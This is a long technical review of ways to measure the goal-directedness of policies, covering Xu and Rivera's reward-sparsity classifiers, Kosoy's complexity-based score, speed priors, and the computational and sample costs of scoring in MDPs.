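The Taxi policies looked like products of dense rewards by the ratio of USS to URS, however long they were trained, although Taxi's own reward is fairly sparse. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can collect its delivery reward only once, whereas a policy trained on random state rewards can keep returning to a good state. When they raised the share of rewarded states in the sparse class from 1% to 10%, the same policies looked much more like products of sparse rewards, so the rating depends heavily on an arbitrary setting.

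### The check with incoherent policies

In the most telling test, Xu and Rivera changed about 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in each trained Taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings should have fallen, but they stayed roughly the same. In another variant, the researchers swapped every action for its neighbour in the numbering, which exchanges south with north and east with west but keeps a stationary taxi stationary. The ratings again did not change. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stays put.

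They also offer a possible defence, which is that the test may have used the wrong definition of incoherence. It used one by the researcher John Wentworth, under which a policy is incoherent if no far-off goal could justify all its choices. Definitions can differ, as in the two-state world, where "always move" is incoherent in Wentworth's sense but scores 1.17 with transition rewards.

This defence doesn't work well for Taxi, because the rewards there were on states. A taxi can almost always stand still by attempting an impossible pickup or drop-off. If it circles among several states, it would do better to stop at the one with the highest reward, so circling is optimal only if their rewards are exactly equal. By Xu and Rivera's exact definition, then, the spoiled policies should have a URS score of about 0, just as "always move" does with state rewards. The trained policies may also contain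 accidental loops, because Q-learning is imperfect, but that only makes them poor substitutes for optimal policies as training examples.

### Activations in Llama-2-7B

In their last experiment, Xu and Rivera applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of the model on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, and others from a single random token per text. Xu and Rivera treat the first method as the counterpart of dense reward and the second as the counterpart of sparse reward. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart by their internal activations.

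Xu and Rivera then tested the classifier on copies fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems. It gave the highest sparsity ratings to models trained on one token per text, lower ratings to those trained on ten, and the lowest to those trained on all tokens. The reported accuracy was above 70% for the dense models. The classifier also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy. They call that result tentative.

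The classifier thus detected a difference in training that carried over to new data, but this is weak evidence about goals. A model trained to predict one token per text is still imitating text and need not be pursuing anything. The experiment also had no MDP, reward function or set of optimal policies, so the classifier's output isn't an estimate of the ratio that defines the score. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may be picking up side effects of fine-tuning and that they haven't shown it works on other models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* relies on behaviour instead, such as how well a model builds towers in a simulated world of blocks.

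### Is the score easier to compute?

Xu and Rivera present their definition as simpler and more easily computable than earlier ones. This is true once the classifier exists, but its training set took 5,000 solves for the small MDPs and 100 runs of Q-learning for Taxi. These amounts are modest, and the Taxi experiments took about three hours on a laptop. If searching for the best utility function takes 100 solves per policy, the classifier would require fewer solves overall when scoring more than 50 policies.

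Using a classifier reduces total computation only if it is used many times. The classifier for small MDPs covers a whole family of environments, because features such as self-loops have the same meaning in all of them. The Taxi networks use Taxi's own states and actions, so another game would require new training policies and a new classifier, unless someone shows that the old one transfers. Xu and Rivera also suggest a way to make training policies with less computation: draw a random value for every state, choose rewards consistent with those values, and take the best action in each state. This avoids planning for much the same reason as ValueWalk does, but it produces a different distribution of policies and therefore a different score.

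Saving computation is of little use if the output isn't the goal-directedness score. Xu and Rivera conclude in the main text that the classifiers measure goal-directedness properly, but in the appendix they call the Taxi generalisation tests inconclusive and report the failed check. The appendix is more convincing. In the small MDPs, the classifiers found features that distinguish optimal from random policies, but Xu and Rivera judged the classifiers by accuracy and loss, which don't show whether the ratios are right. Estimating the volume of reward space for a few hundred ten-state policies would provide true scores to compare with the classifiers' output.

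Even an accurate classifier would replace only part of what fitting a goal provides. It outputs a single number that measures how typical a policy is of reward maximisers in general. MacDermott and colleagues' search also returns the best-fitting utility function, which an observer can inspect and test in a changed environment.

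## What can stand in for a simplicity prior that cannot be computed?

For any policy, some utility function rewards exactly what that policy does, so a score needs a way to rank a goal like "finish in cell 3" above one tailored to the observed behaviour, and the natural way is by description length. A tailored utility function has to contain the policy, so it takes about as many bits to write down as the policy does, while a real goal can be much shorter than the behaviour it explains.

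### Kosoy's definition

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) builds a score directly on this difference in length. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The score of a policy π is the largest value, over all computable utility functions U and all universal machines M, of

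(smallest K(π′) among the policies π′ that do at least as well as π) − K(U, M)

The machine M defines the agent's beliefs about its environment. If M's program is a stream of coin flips, an output with an ℓ-bit program has a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ). This distribution over outputs is the Solomonoff prior, and "doing well" means getting high expected utility under it.

Suppose a goal and the beliefs paired with it take 200 bits to describe, and every policy that does as well as the observed one takes at least 1,000 bits. The score is then at least 800. A utility function tailored to the observed policy would take about 1,000 bits, so the difference would be about 0.

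A computable policy π can't score more than about K(π), because the policies that do at least as well as π include π itself. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, gets the highest score, infinity, because no computable policy can match it.

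A comment on Kosoy's post objects that some strongly goal-directed programs may score low because explicit optimisation algorithms are short. This objection is decisive in a finite MDP with known transitions. Value iteration computes an optimal policy from a utility function and a transition table, so the shortest policy that does at least as well as the observed one is no longer than the utility function, the table and the planning program combined. After the lengths of the utility function and the table are subtracted, no policy can score more than the length of the planning program, perhaps a few hundred bits, however large the MDP is.

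Kosoy accepts the objection and expects this version of the score to be only a toy model. A realistic version would also penalize computation.

### Why no program can compute it

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x can only be approximated from above. If we run all programs in parallel, the length of any program that outputs x is an upper bound on K(x). The bound falls as shorter programs output x, and it eventually reaches K(x). But nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever output x.

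Subtracting one such estimate from another gives a number that can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the true complexities are 30 bits for the policy and 12 for the goal and beliefs:

| Stage of the search | Policy | Goal and beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Later | 35 | 12 | 23 |
| Final | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The difference is too low at first and too high later. The only safe upper limit comes from setting the second term to zero, which adds nothing to the known fact that a policy can't score more than its own description length. For a deterministic policy on a 40-cell grid with four moves, that limit is about 80 bits, or two per cell.

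The rest of the formula also requires knowing which policies do at least as well as π, and Kosoy points out that measuring performance is uncomputable because it involves the Solomonoff prior. A program may also be unable to decide whether two policies tie, since it can compute their utilities only to within some margin of error. In a finite MDP with known transitions and rational utilities, the Bellman recursion solves both problems. But the 40-cell grid still has 2^80 (about 10^24) deterministic policies and a trillion possible goal regions.

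### When a planner counts as a device

A Solomonoff prior is also a problem for Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. In their general theory, the device average covers every computable rule from inputs to outputs, and a rule with an ℓ-bit description gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This average learns quickly, because over a trajectory of any length it loses at most ℓ bits compared with the best rule, where ℓ is the length of that rule's description.

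But a universal machine can run any other machine's programs if each is preceded by a description of that machine. Anything with a short program on one universal machine therefore has a program on any other that is longer by at most the fixed length of the first machine's description. This is the invariance theorem, and it is why theorists often treat the choice of machine as unimportant.

An agent's planner is a program, so combining it with a utility function gives a rule from inputs to outputs, which is a device. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of the planner to the description. If the planner is 300 bits long, the evidence for an agent over a device could never exceed 300 bits, or odds of 2^300 to 1, even after a million steps of perfect behaviour. In a language with a built-in planning command, the planner might take only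 5 bits, and the odds could never exceed 32 to 1.

Devices can be described as agents in much the same way. A utility function that rewards obeying a given deterministic rule is longer than the rule by a fixed number of bits, so evidence for a device has a similar limit, apart from a slowly growing term for the agent's unknown error rate. Two constants therefore determine the contrast between agents and devices, and both depend on the language.

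The published gridworld experiments avoid this problem because none of their devices can plan. Only the general theory uses a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, although MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as using one.

### Charging for running time

The most direct repair is to count how long a program runs as well as how long it is. Leonid Levin's complexity measure, Kt, is the smallest value of

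program length + log₂(running time)

over all programs that output x. A 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps costs about 20 bits, and a 15-bit program that takes 16 steps costs 19. The second program determines Kt, although Kolmogorov complexity would favour the first.

Unlike K, Kt is computable. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a procedure called FAST that works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of length ℓ ≤ i for up to 2^(i − ℓ) steps, so a program that needs t steps finishes in the first phase where i is at least ℓ + log₂ t. Kt(x) is the smallest value of ℓ + log₂ t among programs that output x, so the number of the phase in which x first appears is Kt(x) rounded up to a whole bit.

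This takes a lot of computation. By Filan and colleagues' formula, the first 20 phases take 40 million steps and the first 40 take 86 trillion. The first 80, which an irregular policy on the 40-cell grid might need, would take about 2 × 10^26 steps. Legg and Veness (2011) report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the C-test, an earlier intelligence test based on a very simple machine, required running over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

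A speed prior turns the same idea into a probability distribution. Schmidhuber proposed the original version in *The Speed Prior* (2002). Filan and colleagues show that it weights a program of length ℓ and running time t by 2^(−2ℓ)/t, up to a constant factor, and they propose a variant with weight 2^(−ℓ)/t.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant of Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute, at worst | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
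| Time on sequences that a fast program generates | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Few errors on fast deterministic sequences | Proved | Proved |
| Good predictions for fast random processes | Open | Proved |

"Fast" here means in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues also prove that neither prior can be computed fast in general. If one could, a fast program could compute that prior's prediction at each step and output the opposite symbol. The prior would have to predict this sequence with few errors, but it would be wrong at every step.

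The last row of the table is a problem for scoring because real systems make mistakes, so their behaviour looks random to some degree. The prior that takes less time to compute has no guarantee for such behaviour. Even that prior is impractical in the worst case, since the bound in the proof grows as 2^(2n) steps for a string of n bits, or about 10^48 steps for an 80-bit policy.

Speed priors do little to restore the contrast between agents and devices in small environments. Orseau and colleagues say that these priors greatly weaken the invariance theorem, because they penalize a device that contains a planner for the time it spends planning, but this penalty grows only with the logarithm of that time. Value iteration on the 40-cell grid, with four actions and 100 sweeps, takes 16,000 updates, which adds about 14 bits to an interpreter that already takes hundreds. Even a planner that took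 10^40 steps would add only 133 bits. Similarly, if Kt replaces K in Kosoy's score, the score's ceiling in a finite MDP rises by the logarithm of the planning time, so it remains low wherever planning is feasible.

Orseau and colleagues also warn that everything may start to look like an agent if the prior penalizes devices for running time but doesn't penalize agents for planning. They suggest compensating by giving a goal with an ℓ-bit description a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). They don't explain the factor of two, but it matches the 2ℓ in Schmidhuber's prior, so each bit of description would at least carry the same penalty for goals and devices.

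Doubling the penalty is a poor way to account for planning time. Planning for one goal cell takes about as long as planning for an arbitrary map of rewards, but doubling adds 5.3 bits to the penalty for the first and 40 bits for the second. With 40 one-cell goals, doubling lowers each goal's weight from 1/40 to 1/1,600, so the total weight of all agents falls from 1 to 1/40. Assuming beforehand that devices are 40 times as likely as agents would have the same effect. Xu and Rivera generalise the weight to 2^(−λℓ) for some constant λ and call this a speed prior too, though the formula does not include running time.

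### Goals in a small language

A less ambitious substitute is to replace the universal machine with a small language that can express only goals, and to count the bits needed to describe a goal in that language. This requires no search over programs. On the 40-cell grid, naming one goal cell takes log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. Naming one of the 780 pairs of cells takes 9.6 bits, and marking every cell yes or no takes 40 bits.

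If a goal's prior weight halves with each bit needed to describe it, a one-cell goal starts 34.7 bits ahead of a yes/no map. With four possible moves, a perfect prediction gains 2 bits per step over random guessing. A yes/no map that predicted every move perfectly would therefore need 18 steps to overtake a one-cell goal that predicted no better than chance.

The simpler goal's head start is fixed while the evidence keeps growing, so with enough data even a tailored goal can win. Suppose a deterministic system makes the best move towards some cell in 90% of its steps, and each cell has one best move. A utility function that rewards exactly what the system does takes 80 bits to describe. It gains 2 bits per step, while the one-cell goal with an error rate of 10% gains 1.37, so the tailored goal overtakes the one-cell goal after about 120 steps. A simplicity weight therefore protects against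 tailored goals only for a while. Applying the same length penalty to the baseline gives lasting protection, because a lookup table of the system's moves also takes 80 bits, and a goal of that length explains the moves no better than the table does.

The choice of language matters more than the exact bit counts suggest. CliffWorld, for example, has four rows and ten columns. One language might list goal cells at 5.3 bits each. Another might name any of the 14 rows and columns for 3.8 bits and pick out a cell by crossing two of them. Leaving out the bits that mark the end of a description, the costs are:

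| Goal | Language of cells | Language of lines |
|---|---|---|
| The last cell of one row | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Anywhere on the right-hand edge | 21.3 | 3.8 |

Suppose a walker goes straight along that row to the right-hand edge of an open, windless grid. Moving right is the only optimal move at every step under either goal, so both goals predict the walk equally well and the choice between them depends only on the prior. The language of cells gives odds of 64,000 to 1 in favour of the single cell, while the language of lines gives odds of 14 to 1 in favour of the edge.

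The invariance theorem doesn't help here, because it guarantees only that description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translation program, which could easily be longer than every description in the table. For the same reason, Kosoy's result that changing the machine shifts the score by at most a constant helps only when scores are much larger than the constant. Scores in a finite MDP can't be that large, because the length of a planning program limits them.

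A standard compression program could replace a specially designed language. Legg and Veness describe an earlier intelligence test, for small MDPs with three, six or nine states, that took the length of each environment's description after gzip compression as its complexity. They object that this departs significantly from the measure they wanted to approximate. Gzip would also be too coarse for single goals, because its header and trailer take up 144 bits, more than three times the length of a yes/no map of the grid.

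### Restrictions that need no bit counts

Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity, reasoning that rewards are simpler to specify for a few states or transitions than for all of them. Rewarded states are easy to count, but the count misses every other kind of regularity. CliffWorld's reward is −1 on every ordinary square, so it is non-zero everywhere and counts as maximally complex, although one sentence can describe it. The count also depends on an arbitrary zero point. In a problem that never ends, adding 1 to every reward would not change the optimal policy, but it would make most of CliffWorld's rewards zero.

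A short fixed list of goals, such as the four balloons used by Orseau and colleagues, is the crudest simplicity prior. Each of the four goals has a code length of 2 bits, and every other goal has an infinite code length. The calculation is exact and fast, but the observer must guess the possible goals in advance.

MacDermott and colleagues instead restrict the variables on which a utility function may depend, and they don't penalize any permitted goal more than another. An irregular assignment of 40 utilities to the cells is as acceptable as a single goal cell. Excluding the actions works only if the state doesn't reveal them. If the state recorded the last move, as the contexts of Orseau's devices do, a utility function over states could reward moves again. The restriction is easier to understand than a bit count because it states what it excludes, whereas the effects of a language are hard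 to see without working through examples.

### Sampling programs instead of measuring them

Legg and Veness tested a way around a similar problem with a measure of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) had defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward summed over all computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−K). Nobody can compute these weights, but one can sample environments with similar probabilities. If one writes a program by choosing random bits until it ends, a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs are favored without anyone having to compute K.

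They drew programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for writing a random symbol. Each program served as an environment that read the agent's actions and wrote a reward and an observation. Because some programs never stop, they discarded any that exceeded 1,000 computation steps in one round of interaction. About 90% stayed within the limit. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so an agent acting at random scored zero on average.

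Most tests used 10,000 sampled programs. With episodes of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. From worst to best, they were an agent that acted at random, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI. In shorter episodes the order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which learned slowly.

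The ranking also held when the number of symbols or the order of reward and observation changed. Raising the computation limit had no measurable effect, which is encouraging because the limit makes the sampling feasible. But all these changes were minor variations on one language, and Legg and Veness call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure.

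Random programs written in a goal language would, in the same way, supply goals for a sampled estimate of Orseau and colleagues' agent average. Short goals would come up often enough. A particular cell would appear on average once in 40 draws if the language contained only single cells, whereas a particular 40-bit map would appear about once in a trillion draws.

Sampling doesn't give Kosoy's score, which requires the complexity of particular objects. Legg and Veness acknowledge that their method never reveals the complexity of an environment, only the length of one program that produces it. Kosoy does, however, list two variants that suit sampling better. The first replaces the complexity of the simplest adequate policy with

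log₂(1 / probability that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well)

and the second also replaces the maximum over goals with an average over randomly drawn ones, so that no complexities remain.

The first variant is easy to compute in the corridor if one draws deterministic policies uniformly instead of as random programs. A quarter of them reach cell 3, which gives 2 bits. Naming one of three final cells takes 1.6 bits, so a walker that always goes right scores 2 − 1.6, or 0.4 bits, for this goal. With eleven cells and ten moves, only one policy in 1,024 reaches the far end, and the score is 10 − 3.5, or 6.5 bits. A walker that goes right nine times in ten gets the same scores as one that always goes right, because every deterministic policy either always reaches the end or never does.

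Drawing policies uniformly also ignores how simple the successful ones are. With 101 cells and 100 moves, the perfect walker would score about 93 bits, even though it only ever goes right. If policies were drawn as random programs, "always go right" would come up often, and the score would stay low however long the corridor was. Estimating high scores by counting is impractical with either method, since an event with probability 2^-40 takes about a trillion draws to observe once. Kosoy slightly prefers the original definition, and it is an open problem whether the variants agree with it up to a constant.

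## How does the cost grow with the number of states?

Kosoy's original score is uncomputable. For the other scores, most of the running time is the number of planning problems solved multiplied by the time each one takes. The number of states mainly affects the time per problem.

### One planning solve

Each backward step of the Bellman recursion computes a value for every action in every state by averaging over the possible next states. If any state can follow any other, a step takes states² × actions multiplications. In most environments an action can lead to only a few next states (its successors), and a program that stores only those needs states × actions × successors multiplications. CliffWorld has two successors per action, one for when the wind blows and one for when it doesn't.

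| Multiplications per step, four actions | 40 states | 1 million states |
|---|---|---|
| Any state can follow any other | 6,400 | 4 trillion |
| Two successors per action | 320 | 8 million |

At a billion multiplications per second, a step with a million states takes over an hour using the full transition table and 8 milliseconds using a sparse one. The full table would fill 32 terabytes, while the sparse table needs 64 megabytes for its probabilities.

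Soft value iteration adds one exponential per action and one logarithm per state. These operations are slower than multiplications, but their number grows only in proportion to the number of states.

A problem with a fixed number of decisions needs one backward step for each decision. In CliffWorld, a score of 37.8 nats implies at least 28 decisions if the agent has four actions, since each decision can contribute at most log 4 nats. With 28 steps, solving the problem takes about 9,000 multiplications, so a laptop was enough.

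Larger environments usually need longer horizons too. Crossing a square grid of a million cells from corner to corner takes 1,998 moves, so a solve takes 16 billion multiplications, or 16 seconds. In a corridor of a million cells, reaching the far end takes a million moves, and a solve takes over two hours. Solve time therefore grows as the number of states to the power 1.5 in square grids and as the square of the number of states in corridors.

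Without a fixed end, the discount factor determines the number of sweeps. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, all values start at 0, and the largest error should fall below 0.001. Since each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ, the number of sweeps required is at most:

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 88 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,146 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 13,809 |

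Computing soft values takes slightly more sweeps because they include a bonus for randomness. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the number of sweeps rises from 88 to 96. A high β also requires more accurate values, because an error of e in the action values can change a predicted log-probability by up to 2βe. Keeping the predictions as accurate at β = 1,000 as at β = 1 takes 153 sweeps.

### What each method costs

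The next table compares a grid of 40 cells and 50 moves with one of a million cells and 2,000 moves. Both have four actions and two successors per action, so a solve takes 16,000 multiplications in the small grid and 16 billion in the large one. Fitting MEG also requires computing the expected utility of each model policy, which doubles the computation in every trial.

| Method | Planning solves | Likelihood evaluation | 40 cells | 1 million cells | Basis for the counts |
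|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, known goal | 20 | One more sweep through the moves | 640,000 | 640 billion | Steps of Algorithm 1, assuming 20 values of β |
| MEG, searched goal | 1,000 | One more sweep through the moves | 32 million | 32 trillion | Steps of Algorithm 2, assuming 1,000 updates |
| Agents and devices, four goals | 4 | Goals × recorded steps, or 50 times that with switching | 64,000 | 64 billion | Solves and likelihood cost published by Orseau and colleagues |
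| Agents and devices, one goal per cell | One per cell | As above | 640,000 | 16 quadrillion | Same formula with a longer list |
| Classifier | 5,000 for training, then none | One run of the classifier | 80 million | 80 trillion | Number of solves published by Xu and Rivera for ten-state MDPs |

The totals in the two cell columns are step counts, not measured running times, and they exclude likelihood evaluation and classifier training. At a billion multiplications per second, the large grid takes about a minute for four goals, 11 minutes for a known goal, 9 hours for a searched goal and 22 hours for the classifier's training policies. A million states are therefore manageable on a single processor core if transitions are sparse. If any state could follow any other, the known-goal computation would take ten years instead of 11 minutes.

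The table probably understates how much computation a search takes in large environments, because it keeps the number of solves fixed. A utility table for the large grid has a million weights instead of 40, and fitting them may take many more updates. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their gradient method may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. A classifier would presumably also need more training policies as the policies get longer.

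Without wind, reaching a cell as soon as possible is a shortest-path problem. A search that spreads outwards from the goal considers each move once, so solving the large grid for all million goals, one per cell, takes about 4 trillion steps, or just over an hour. A program that ignores this structure would take half a year.

### Exact planning

Value iteration approaches the correct values but may not reach them exactly. A small error in the values causes only a small error in the MEG score. But the agent side of Orseau and colleagues' comparison depends on which actions are exactly optimal, and even a tiny error can make the second-best action appear best.

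Suppose γ = 0.5 and an agent can either take a single reward of 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ now or move to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The second option is worth exactly 1, so it is better by 2⁻⁵⁰. Value iteration starting from 0 ranks the first option higher for 50 sweeps, ties the two on sweep 51, and ranks the second higher only from sweep 52. Adding binary digits to the reward can delay the correct ranking by any number of sweeps.

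An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, regardless of how many digits the numbers have. A weakly polynomial algorithm may take more steps when the numbers have more digits. Feinberg and Huang proved in 2014 that value iteration is not strongly polynomial for discounted problems.

Policy iteration evaluates a policy, switches to better actions, and repeats. The simplex method is a general algorithm for linear programming that, on an MDP, changes one state's action at a time. Ye (2011) proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* that both methods are strongly polynomial if the discount factor γ is fixed. The bound grows as γ approaches 1. For 40 states and four actions, it is about 380,000 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 68 million at γ = 0.999, ignoring constant factors.

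Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, removed the dependence on γ for worlds without chance, such as the corridor. Their bound is about 22 billion rounds for 40 states and four actions. It is of theoretical interest, since they also cite a specialised algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of state-action pairs, a product of 6,400 here.

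For MDPs with random transitions, *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) gives a faster way to turn approximate solutions into exact ones. The algorithm solves the MDP approximately, uses the result to show that some action can't be part of any optimal policy, deletes that action and repeats. In the worst case, the deterministic version deletes only one action per round. The randomised version compares the approximate values with a randomly chosen policy, which lets it delete more actions per round on average. Its expected number of rounds grows with the number of states instead of state-action pairs, apart from logarithmic factors.

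With S states and N state-action pairs, one bound for an exact method grows as S²N + S^3.5, compared with N⁴ for an earlier exact method by Ye. On a 40-state grid with four actions per state, that is about 660,000 steps instead of 655 million. With a million states, it is about 10²¹ steps, which would take about 30,000 years at a billion steps per second. At the same speed, value iteration with γ = 0.99 gets within 0.001 of the right values for a million states in about nine seconds if each action has two successors.

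Some of Graur and colleagues' other bounds depend on how fast computers can multiply matrices. The team used a matrix multiplication exponent of about 2.37, which OpenAI lowered to 2.25 in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI then proved that algorithms restricted to ordinary arithmetic can't do better. For a million states, the new exponent makes that part of the bound about five times smaller.

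### The 2026 linear programming result

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation. Weakly polynomial algorithms had been known since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method.

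The result covers discounted planning because every discounted MDP is a linear program. The unknowns are the state values, and the task is to make their sum as small as possible while keeping each state's value at least as large as the value of every action there. In a world with states A and B where each step spent in A earns 1, the actions are "stay" and "move", and γ = 0.9, the constraints are:

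| Action | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | V(A) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(A) |
| Move from A | V(A) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(B) |
| Stay in B | V(B) ≥ 0.9 V(B) |
| Move from B | V(B) ≥ 0.9 V(A) |

The smallest values that satisfy the constraints are V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 9. The first and last constraints then hold with equality, which identifies the optimal actions. Ye's theorem required a fixed discount factor, and Post and Ye's required deterministic transitions. The new algorithm needs neither condition, so it settles the question for every discount factor below 1. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, adds that OpenAI also found a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player stochastic games with perfect information.

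OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the shortest path along edges between any two corners of a polyhedron has a length at most polynomial in the polyhedron's dimension and number of facets. Since the textbook simplex method moves along such edges, it can't be polynomial for all linear programs. This doesn't make MDPs any harder, because Post and Ye show that the corners of an MDP's polyhedron correspond to its deterministic policies, and each step changes the action in one state. With 40 states, any deterministic policy is therefore at most 40 steps from the optimal one, though the algorithm still has to find the path.

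The new algorithm changes little for goal-directedness scores. MEG uses soft-optimal policies, whose probabilities involve exponentials, so a computer has to approximate them anyway. With a fixed number of moves, the ordinary Bellman recursion was already exact. Methods that need optimal actions in discounted problems gain a guarantee, but in practice one can treat actions as tied when their values differ by less than a small tolerance. A running time polynomial in the number of states also helps little when there are astronomically many states.

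### How quickly states multiply

Suppose 16 of CliffWorld's 40 squares each contain a switch that flips when the agent steps on it. Each state must now include the setting of every switch as well as the agent's position, which gives 40 × 2¹⁶, or about 2.6 million, states. The grid still has 40 squares, and the agent still has four moves.

| Switches | States | Memory for one value per state | Time per sweep |
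|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 320 bytes | Under a microsecond |
| 16 | 2.6 million | 21 megabytes | 0.02 seconds |
| 30 | 43 billion | 344 gigabytes | 6 minutes |
| 40 | 44 trillion | 352 terabytes | 4 days |

The number of states also grows when the utility function depends on past moves. If it depends on the last ten, each state must record them, and with four possible moves per step, this multiplies the number of states by about a million.

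Planning needs only the original 40 states if the switches don't affect the agent's movement and the candidate goals concern only its position, because the soft-optimal policies then ignore the switches. The observed agent may still react to the switches, but we can estimate its expected utility from recordings. This shortcut fails if a switch opens a door or the candidate goals include turning switches on.

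Limiting the computation to states that the observed policy visits doesn't solve the problem either. A soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, so its values depend on every state the agent could have reached.

### Hardness results

A few dozen rules can describe the grid with 40 switches, although its state table has 44 trillion rows. An algorithm might avoid building the table by planning directly from the rules. However, Michael Littman showed in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (1997) that deciding whether a successful plan exists for problems described this way is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably take exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every compactly described MDP in polynomial time. Particular MDPs may still be easy, as in the example with irrelevant switches.

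If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, Littman's problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

Partial observation makes planning hard even when the state table is small. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete if the agent can't see the full state. This is because the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are over a million possible histories after 20 steps. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some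 plan succeeds with more than a given probability.

The definition of MEG covers cases where the agent doesn't see the full state. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can smell which direction the cheese is in but doesn't know its own position. Their two algorithms, however, apply only to MDPs, where the agent sees the state.

These theorems are about planning, but scoring can be hard even when the observer already knows the goal and an optimal policy. Suppose an agent sets n switches one after another and succeeds if the final setting satisfies a given logical formula. A policy that always succeeds has a MEG of log(2ⁿ / number of successful settings). With 16 switches and eight successful settings, that is log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. Anyone who knows the exact score can therefore calculate how many settings satisfy the formula, and counting them is at least as hard as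 any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

Older papers often give more precise lower bounds by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean, though the new algorithm's running time is only slightly less than exponential. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the bounds that relied on the hypothesis could still be true, but they have lost their support. Littman's result doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

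### When the transitions must be learned

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. If they aren't, the observer has to estimate them by trying actions, and the number of trials can matter more than the computing time. With four actions and 100 samples of each action in each state, this takes 16,000 trials for 40 states and 400 million for a million states.

The closest theory concerns IRL. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli study how many samples it takes to estimate the set of all reward functions that make an expert's behaviour optimal. They assume a finite MDP with a fixed horizon H and a simulator that the learner can query for any state and action. With S states, A actions, an allowed error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as

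H³ × S × A × (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

They also show that sampling all states and actions equally often achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

The formula contains a second S because the bound covers all reward functions at once. Learning a good policy for one known reward with a simulator takes a number of samples proportional to S × A. Going from 40 to 400 states multiplies that number by 10, but it multiplies the IRL bound by about 94 at 95% confidence.

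*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) also studies finite MDPs with a fixed horizon. It gives IRL algorithms that need only polynomial numbers of samples and computing steps, both when the learner can explore and when it has only existing recordings. With recordings alone, the number of samples depends on how well they cover the relevant states. Under these assumptions, IRL can need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it doesn't need exponentially more data or computation.

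However, recovering rewards is a different task from computing a score. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so the set of rewards that Metelli and colleagues estimate includes it whatever the system does. Even learning that set perfectly would not show whether the system pursues a goal. A known-goal score also doesn't require finding a reward function.

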